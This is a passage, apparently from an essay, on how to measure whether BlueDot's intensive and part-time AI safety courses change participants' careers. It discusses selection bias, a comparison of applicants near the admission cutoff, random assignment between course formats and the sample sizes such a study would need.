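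Having to clear a week probably makes the intensive's results look better, because people between jobs can do so easily and are also the most likely to start a new job soon. Students on holiday have the time too, but may not graduate for another year. The organiser of the four-day programme thought the format suited students better than professionals because students could more easily find the time. The part-time version is a good answer to the complaint that the intensive excludes busy people, but it also means the two groups will differ in ways that affect their careers.

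BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to move into AI safety. A graduate's new role may therefore have more to do with the grant than with the course, whichever version of the course they took.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. These two groups should be very similar, so a clear difference in their later careers would suggest that the programme had an effect. Programmes could do this with old application scores and public career information, as long as they handle consent properly. Most fellowships are too small to do it alone, but BlueDot's rounds are much larger and probably big enough. One objection is that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a programme's impact, and they are rarely near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replies that these people are also the most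 likely to have succeeded without the programme.

That comparison would test whether the course works, but not whether one week is better than five. To test that, BlueDot could ask applicants whether they could manage either version, and randomly assign those who could to one of the two. Kidd objects to random admission at MATS because it would waste mentors' scarce time on weaker fellows. That objection wouldn't apply here, because everyone would still get a place on the same course.

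A trial like this could measure completion quickly. If the true completion rates were 82% and 96%, as in the invented example, about 75 people on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. BlueDot would need somewhat more in practice, because members of a cohort influence one another. Measuring the effect on careers would take far longer, since detecting a rise from 25% to 30% in the share who find roles would require about 1,250 people on each version. The results would apply only to people who can free up a week, but only those people have to choose between the two versions.
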